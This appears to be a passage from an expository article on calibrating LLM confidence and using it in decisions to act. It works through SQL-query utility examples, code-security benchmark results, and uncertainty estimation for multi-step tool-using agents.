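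Phrase probabilities depend on the prompt too. In a separate experiment with GPT-4.1-mini and an older small GPT-4 model, paraphrasing the prompt left the recalibrated estimates within a preset margin in 93.8% and 100% of cases, respectively. Putting the evidence before the definitions lowered these rates to 70.8% and 81.3%.

Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, compared self-assessment with agreement on questions about tables. One form of agreement presents the same table in four file formats and counts how many of the four answers match. On 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 99.5% but was right 76.2% of the time, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.522. These are the AUROC values on TableBench, a harder set of 836 questions:

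| Model | Stated | True or false | Agreement across formats | Agreement among five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.697 | 0.624 | 0.776 | 0.854 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.756 | 0.423 | 0.794 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.747 | 0.699 | 0.776 | 0.828 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.852 | not run |
| GPT-4o | 0.723 | 0.768 | not run | not run |

Agreement did better wherever Voss ran both kinds of method on this set. Gemini's true-or-false score was worse than guessing, so its wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than its right ones. But Gemini was the exception on the Wikipedia tables, where its stated confidence ranked answers better than agreement across formats did (0.812 against 0.776). None of the five models is current.

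Stated confidence needs only one call, while the two kinds of agreement took four and five. Recalibration adds little computation, but it only corrects the scale of the confidence scores. For Llama on the Wikipedia tables, it reduced ECE from 0.315 to below 0.05 but left AUROC at 0.518.

### Does the number follow the description?

The main advantage of asking the model is that someone can ask about any event they can describe. A class probability always concerns what the model would write, but someone can also ask the model how likely it is that a reviewer will accept a patch or that a query will still work next month. The comparisons by Dixon, Voss, and Xia and colleagues all keep the described event fixed, so they don't test whether the model's stated confidence changes appropriately when the description changes.

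This is easy to test with nested events. A query that returns the right rows on every valid database also returns them today, so a model's confidence that a query is right on every valid database should never exceed its confidence that the query is right today. This check needs no labels, but a model could pass it by giving the same number for both events. A stronger test is to label the same queries separately for each event. If 80% are right today and 55% are right on every valid database, calibrated confidences must average 0.80 for the first event and 0.55 for the second. A model that averages 0.80 for both is overconfident about the second by 25 percentage points.

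## Choosing the event for a decision to act

For the query about accounts without an approval, one model and one prompt gave confidences of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80, depending on which queries count as the same. Someone deciding whether to run the query needs one of these numbers, and the right one depends on what they will use the query for.

### Which outputs may share a class

Suppose a company uses the query to suspend accounts. A correct list is worth 1 to the company. A wrong list costs 3 because it suspends the wrong customers, and an empty list also costs 3 because unapproved accounts stay open. These numbers are utilities, which measure how good or bad a result is for the person who has to live with it. They depend on the data:

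| Query | String probability | Utility with no NULL | Utility with a NULL account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT EXISTS | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| LEFT JOIN | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| NOT IN | 0.25 | 1 | −3 |
| Outdated flag | 0.20 | −3 | −3 |

Two outputs may share a class if they have the same utility in every circumstance that matters, meaning every circumstance that can occur while the output is in use. Expected utility then depends only on the class probabilities:

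1. Write u(z, s) for the utility of acting on output z in circumstance s, and q(s) for the probability of s. The average utility of z is U(z), the sum of q(s) × u(z, s) over all circumstances. If the system draws an output at random and acts on it, its expected utility is the sum of p(z | x) × U(z) over all outputs.
2. Outputs in one class have the same utility in every circumstance, so they have the same average. Call it Uₖ for class k.
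3. Adding up the terms class by class gives the sum of P(class k | x) × Uₖ. The string probabilities now matter only through their totals.

A coarser grouping can hide a loss in expected utility. Suppose the NOT EXISTS and NOT IN queries share a class and a NULL is certain to appear. Moving 0.10 of probability from the NOT EXISTS query to the NOT IN query leaves the class probability unchanged but lowers expected utility by 0.40.

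If the company runs the query once, today, only the column without a NULL matters, and the first three queries form one class with probability 0.80. If it saves the query as a nightly job, both columns matter. The NOT IN query then no longer belongs to that class, and the class's probability falls to 0.55.

### How high the probability must be

Suppose a right action gains G, a wrong one loses L, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the probability of being right is p, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L. This is at least 0 when p(G + L) ≥ L, so the rule is

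act if p ≥ L / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 3, the threshold is 0.75. If the class probabilities are calibrated, we can use them as p:

| Job | Probability of being right | Expected utility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts once, today | 0.80 | 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 | act |
| Save the query as a nightly job | 0.55 | 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.80 | don't act |

The model might have written the NOT IN query for the nightly job, in which case a single NULL would stop all suspensions until somebody noticed.

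The job's value depends heavily on calibration. If classes with probability 0.80 were right only 60% of the time, today's job would be worth 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60. The numbers also apply only to a query that nobody has read. An engineer who sees that the system chose NOT EXISTS would probably treat the NOT IN drafts as slips, not as evidence against that choice.

Requiring the query to be right on every database is also cautious. Suppose a NULL appears with probability q while the nightly job is in use. The NOT IN query is then worth (1 − q) − 3q = 1 − 4q, and the whole job is worth 0.55 + 0.25 × (1 − 4q) − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 − q. A company that puts the chance of a NULL below 20% should save the job after all.

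Doing nothing is often not the best alternative. Suppose the company can ask a person who always gets the list right, at a cost of 0.5. Asking is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which beats the 0.20 from running today's query unchecked. With a checking cost c, acting alone is better only if

p ≥ 1 − c / (G + L)

which is 0.875 here.

A second model is cheaper than a person but can also be wrong. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) adds the cost of calling each model to a penalty for a wrong answer, and examines whether confidence in the first answer is enough to decide whether to call the second model. It isn't always enough, because the decision also depends on how likely the second model is to be right. With a penalty of 4 and a cost of 0.5 for the second model, calling it is worthwhile only if it is at least 12.5 percentage points more likely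 to be right than the first. If the first model's confidence is 0.80, we should send the question to the second model if it would be right 95% of the time, but not if it would be right only 85% of the time.

### Several acceptable results, and a few terrible ones

The event behind a decision can be a union of classes. Suppose someone asks for a meeting room for six on Tuesday morning. Of ten sampled bookings, four are for room A, four are for room B and two are for a room that seats only four. The largest class contains 0.4 of the bookings, but 0.8 of them are acceptable. Rooms A and B needn't be equally useful, since B may have a better screen, but either is much better than no booking. The decision to let the system book a room should therefore use 0.8, while the choice between A and B still depends on the separate classes. Ilia and Aziz's share of adequate answers estimates the probability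 of such a union.

The largest class also says nothing about how harmful the other classes are. Imagine two systems that write scripts to delete old log files. Both write a correct script 95% of the time, for a gain of 1. When the first system is wrong, it leaves some files behind, at a cost of 3. The second makes the same mistake 4% of the time, but 1% of its scripts delete the customer database, at a cost of 200:

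first system: 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80

second system: 0.95 − 0.04 × 3 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.17

The threshold formula still works if L is the average loss among wrong outputs. For the second system, L is 42.4, which puts the threshold at 0.977. It is hard to discover from samples that L is so high, because a sample of ten scripts would contain none of the dangerous kind about 90% of the time. Running the script under an account that can't access the database protects far better than drawing more samples.

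### Uncertainty measured in losses

Some answers are nearly right, and an event with a yes-or-no outcome ignores this. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, start from a function S(y′, y) that gives the utility of replying y′ when the correct response is y. The system picks the reply with the highest expected utility, treating the model's distribution as its beliefs about the correct response. Its uncertainty is the loss it still expects from that reply, known as the Bayes risk:

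uncertainty = the smallest value, over all candidate replies y′, of the expected loss from y′

If the loss is 0 for a reply with the correct meaning and 1 for any other, this is 1 minus the probability of the largest meaning class. Other losses give other measures. Suppose an organiser asks how many guests have confirmed and orders that many chairs, and each chair too many or too few costs 1. Here are two possible distributions:

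| Model's answers | Probabilities | Semantic entropy | Best number to order | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 101, 102 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.09 | 101 | 0.7 |
| 100, 101, 500 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.09 | 101 | 120.1 |

Both rows have the same class probabilities and entropy, but only the second should worry the organiser. In both rows, the best number to order isn't the most likely one.

The measure also has to match how the system picks its reply. If the system returned a random sample rather than the best number, the expected loss in the first row would be 0.9 instead of 0.7.

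Predicted losses can be calibrated in the same way as probabilities. Among cases with a predicted loss of 0.7, the actual loss should average 0.7. Checking this doesn't require anyone to decide whether an answer of 101 is "correct" when 102 guests have confirmed.

Meaning classes are a special case, and they can mislead. In an example from Wang and Holmes, a model is certain of an answer and of many supporting facts, but mentions different facts each time. Few of its replies entail one another, so its semantic uncertainty is high. If the utility scored only the answer, the uncertainty would be close to zero.

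Their approach has its own merging rule, which they trace to the statistician Leonard Savage. Two possible correct responses are interchangeable if every reply would score the same against both. In the table of queries, this rule would merge identical columns, whereas the rule for outputs merges identical rows.

Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, apply the same idea to tasks on which experts disagree, such as choosing a tutoring strategy or scoring a scientific paper. Their rule picks the output with the highest utility averaged over the possible strategies or scores. They compare it with a risk-averse rule, which picks the output whose worst case is best. An invented tutoring example shows how the two can differ:

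| Reply | Utility if a hint is best (70%) | Utility if a worked example is best (30%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific hint | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| Worked example | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| "Have another look at your answer" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

The risk-averse rule chooses the vague reply, which is never very wrong but doesn't help much. Daheim and Gurevych found this preference for generic outputs in experiments with Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral 3.2 24B and a tutoring model with 7 billion parameters. Averaging tended to do better, but it relies on sensible probabilities, which models don't always produce. Without solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3 14B gave a single review score a probability close to 1.

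One objection is that people rarely know their utilities. Daheim and Gurevych point out that the averaging rule guarantees a good decision only for the utility someone specified, and that a badly chosen utility leads to confident mistakes.

A simple decision to act often requires only a rough estimate of L/G, the ratio of the loss from a wrong suspension to the gain from a right one. Acting is worthwhile when L/G ≤ p/(1 − p), which is 4 for p = 0.80 and about 1.2 for p = 0.55. At p = 0.80, the company only needs to judge whether the ratio is above or below 4.

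Merging outputs requires even less, since we only have to know which differences don't matter. But which differences matter can change after the decision. If a colleague finds today's one-off query next month and schedules it to run every night, the 0.80 no longer applies.

### Same result, different consequences

Behaviour classes usually group programs by the values they return, but programs that return the same value can differ in other ways. Two functions may return the same list of customers, but one also emails it to someone. Two queries may return the same rows, but one takes a second while the other locks a busy table for an hour or needs an administrator's permissions. A test system can catch some of these differences if it also records and compares changed files and rows, network connections, permissions and running time.

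Security flaws are harder to catch because they may have no effect until an attacker sends the right input. For example, the Python library PyYAML, which is often used to read settings files, has a safe loading function and an unsafe one. Both return the same settings from an ordinary file, but the unsafe one can run code that an attacker has hidden in the file. Two programs that differ only in which function they call can share a class if they load only a company's own files, but they must be in separate classes if they load files uploaded by strangers.

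Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, measured how often working code is insecure. They used CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short programming tasks in five languages. Each task has one set of tests that checks whether the program works and another that runs it on an attack input. The prompts don't mention security. They tested 32 models, with 100 programs per model and task.

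Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share for the older GPT-4o was 30%, so OpenAI's models have improved. Google's newer models write working code and secure code more often than its older ones, but the gap between the two rates has hardly changed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the functional tests 94% of the time, but passed both kinds of test only 66% of the time. If we required a calibrated confidence of at least 0.75 before using its code, we would use the code if the confidence was about passing the functional tests, but not if it was about passing both kinds.

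Agreement among samples is a poor guide to this kind of failure, because programs can agree perfectly while sharing the same security flaw. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that nearly every model, old or new, produced code that wrote outside input into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

In the YAML task, about one in five working Python programs used the safe loader, and all of those were secure. Most programs used the unsafe loader, which the prompt had already imported, so the most common choice was the wrong one.

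Newer models also introduced some flaws. In one task, the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the user's search text as a regular expression, which describes a pattern to match, while earlier models had used plain text search. Both can give the same results for ordinary words, but a malicious regular expression can keep a server busy for a very long time.

Security tests alone are not enough either. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that a program can pass every security test by returning a constant, because it never reaches the code an attacker would exploit. The useful event is therefore that the same program passes both the functional and the security tests.

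Failure rates are higher when coding agents handle larger tasks. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports that more than 70% of the functionally correct code its agents wrote had exploitable vulnerabilities. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), six frontier agents completed most of 450 tasks but secured few of them, and they almost never succeeded when the weakness depended on a policy the request didn't state. Both benchmarks, like CWEval, consist of tasks in which a security mistake is possible, so their rates don't apply to all code, but they do suggest what to expect when an agent writes a login page.

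Telling the model what to protect against seems to help. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on BaxBench, a set of tasks in writing the server side of web applications. The share of solutions that were both correct and secure rose from 0.61 without a reminder to 0.82 with one that pointed to the relevant weaknesses. The test was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

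The study also shows that security and functional tests can conflict. When the model was given a list of security requirements, it failed the functional tests on six tasks that it had passed without the list. In four of them, the code was stricter than the task required. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1", and whether that counts as a failure depends on who will use the program.

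A model knowing how to prevent an attack is a different event from its program preventing it, so asking about the model's knowledge doesn't tell us whether the program will block the attack. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that models which understood secure-coding principles better also tended to write safer code, but often failed to apply a principle they knew. Some programs appeared to follow the right principle but remained exploitable, while others blocked the attack in a way the researchers hadn't listed.

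### Tool calls and the states they leave behind

An agent carries out a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, and reading the results. For a single step, *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) treats two output strings as the same action only if the software performs the same operation for both in the current state. The state matters because "delete the newest file" and "delete report.txt" are the same action only while report.txt is the newest file.

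Comparing individual calls is too strict for judging a whole task. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) gives an example in which calls that fill a tank by different amounts lead to the same final state, but a strict comparison marks one of them as wrong. The benchmark therefore also compares the final state of the system with the intended one. This is close to a behaviour class for agents and, like a behaviour class, it misses differences outside what is compared. For example, two agents may leave identical bookings in the database even though one sent the customer five confusing emails.

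Other methods compare the steps themselves. *AgentLens* (2026) uses a list of matching rules, each with its own confidence. Two steps with identical content match with confidence 1.0, and two that target the same function or class match with confidence 0.90. These rules are reasonable for comparing how coding agents work, but not for deciding whether to accept a change, because two edits to the same function can match even if one fixes a bug and the other adds one.

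Reinforcement learning has a precise version of the merging rule for sequences, called bisimulation. Two states are equivalent if they bring the same immediate reward and lead to equivalent states. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, turn this into a score for agents. They start two runs from the same state and compare the actions at each step, assigning a distance of 0 if each action entails the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. They add up the distances, giving later steps less weight.

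Rewards are usually unknown while an agent is working, so the score relies on an entailment model instead. It therefore groups actions by that model's output rather than by their consequences, and entailment models did badly on code and SQL in the comparisons described earlier. Still, training Qwen models to be more consistent by this measure improved their final progress on tasks in all eight combinations of model and benchmark.

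### From confident steps to a finished task

If an agent needs 20 steps and each succeeds independently with probability 0.98, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. That is below the threshold of 0.75, although each step is far above it. To reach 0.75 over 20 steps, each step would need a success probability of about 0.986.

Real steps are rarely independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) use a coin toss in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* to show why calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the task. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed exactly when a coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each step, and the product of the two confidences is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, 0.5 is still calibrated for each step and the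 product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the exact probability is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time, the probability that all of them succeed in a run can range from 0.60 to 0.98. It is 0.60 if no two steps ever fail in the same run, and 0.98 if the steps always fail together.

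If one failed step ruins a task, and each step fails with probability λ given that all the earlier ones succeeded, a task of T steps succeeds with probability (1 − λ)ᵀ. With λ = 0.02, a 20-step task succeeds with probability 0.67. If the agent notices every failure and can retry once, with the same independent chance of success, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.02² = 0.9996 and the whole task with probability 0.99. Noticing errors can therefore matter more than making each step slightly more reliable.

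Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent does household tasks. In both models they tested, success at one step was correlated with success at the next, so after the first few steps, multiplying the average success rates underestimated the chance that every step would succeed. The effect was much weaker in chains of questions, where it appeared in only one of four conditions.

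In experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' own confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence late in a run.

Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, found similarly weak results on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Token probabilities, entropy and stated confidence from GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 predicted task success with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69.

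A broader comparison comes from Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*. They used three τ²-bench domains and a set of multi-step tool tasks, with five models: GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and MiniMax-M3. For each task they scored one run, in some cases by comparing it with three more. The table gives the best AUROC in each family of scores, averaged over models and datasets:

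| What the score uses | Extra runs | Scores in the family | Mean of the best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | 0 | at least 12 | 0.628 |
| The model's judgement of its own run | 0 | 2 | 0.691 |
| Agreement on the kinds of action taken | 3 | 4 | 0.705 |
| Agreement between final messages | 3 | 1 | 0.603 |
| Agreement on the outcome, according to a model judge | 3 | 1 | 0.686 |

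Picking each family's best score after seeing the results favours families with more scores. Agreement on the outcome had only one score and still came close to the top. Token probabilities did poorly despite having the most scores, and their results were also erratic. For Qwen3.5 9B on the telecom tasks, the same score had an AUROC of 0.725 when averaged over the run but 0.228 when the steps were combined another way.

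The judge of outcomes was fairly reliable. When Bouchard and Chauhan checked it against the actual database states for 1,365 pairs of runs, 88% of the pairs it called equivalent were equivalent, and it found 93% of all equivalent pairs. But agreement between runs is weak evidence of success when most runs fail. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, and on those tasks the score had an AUROC of 0.342, worse than guessing, because two failed runs often had the same outcome.

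### Before an action that cannot be undone

All the scores in that comparison are available only after the run has finished, when the agent may already have cancelled the flight. Comparing complete runs in advance requires a copy of the environment where actions have no real consequences.

Bouchard and Chauhan tried a version that runs before each action. They kept the conversation fixed and sampled only GPT-4o-mini's next action several times. On airline tasks, agreement among these actions predicted task success with an AUROC of at most 0.588.

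Training can make an agent's confidence less useful for deciding whether to act. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to decide when to call a tool, ask the user, answer directly or admit that it can't help. Rewarding only correct decisions raised the share of cases that were wrong but had low uncertainty from 34.5% to 70.2%. Adding a reward for keeping wrong decisions more uncertain than right ones restored much of that difference and raised accuracy from 72.5% to 80.8%.

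Even a perfect estimate of the risk wouldn't settle whether to step in. Lin and colleagues define the advantage of an intervention as

advantage = expected utility if we intervene now − expected utility if we let the agent continue

An agent may be equally likely to open the wrong file and to email the wrong person. Opening the wrong file takes a moment to correct, but the email may be impossible to undo, so checking the recipient before sending is much more useful than checking the file before opening it.

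Several systems focus their effort on actions that are hard to undo. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a weaker model carries out searches and lookups on its own, because the system can drop a wrong lookup from the agent's history. A stronger model steps in only before an action that changes something. *ReDAct* (2026) instead lets a larger model replace any proposed action whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A system could combine the two rules by setting a stricter threshold for actions that are harder to undo. Lookups can also cause harm, since a web search can reveal a customer's name to an outside company.

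Some checks don't need a confidence score. *StateMirror* (2026) lists the conditions a coding agent's action depends on, such as a file existing or a package being available, and tests them in the real environment before the action runs. This catches actions based on false assumptions, but not a valid command that deletes the wrong file.

The nightly suspension job could use similar checks. Finding the accounts only requires a lookup, so the system can count them before suspending anyone and raise an alarm if there are none or unusually many. The company could also forbid NULL in the account number column, which would put NOT IN back in the class and let the job pass at 0.80.

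Another option is to reduce the harm from mistakes. If suspensions were easy to reverse, the loss from a wrong list might be 1 instead of 3. That alone wouldn't be enough, because the loss from an empty list would still be 3, and the job would be worth 0.55 − 0.25 × 3 − 0.20 × 1 = −0.40. But if the alarm also led someone to fix an empty list quickly, reducing that loss to 1 as well, the threshold would fall to 0.5 and the job would pass at 0.55 without any change to the query or the database.
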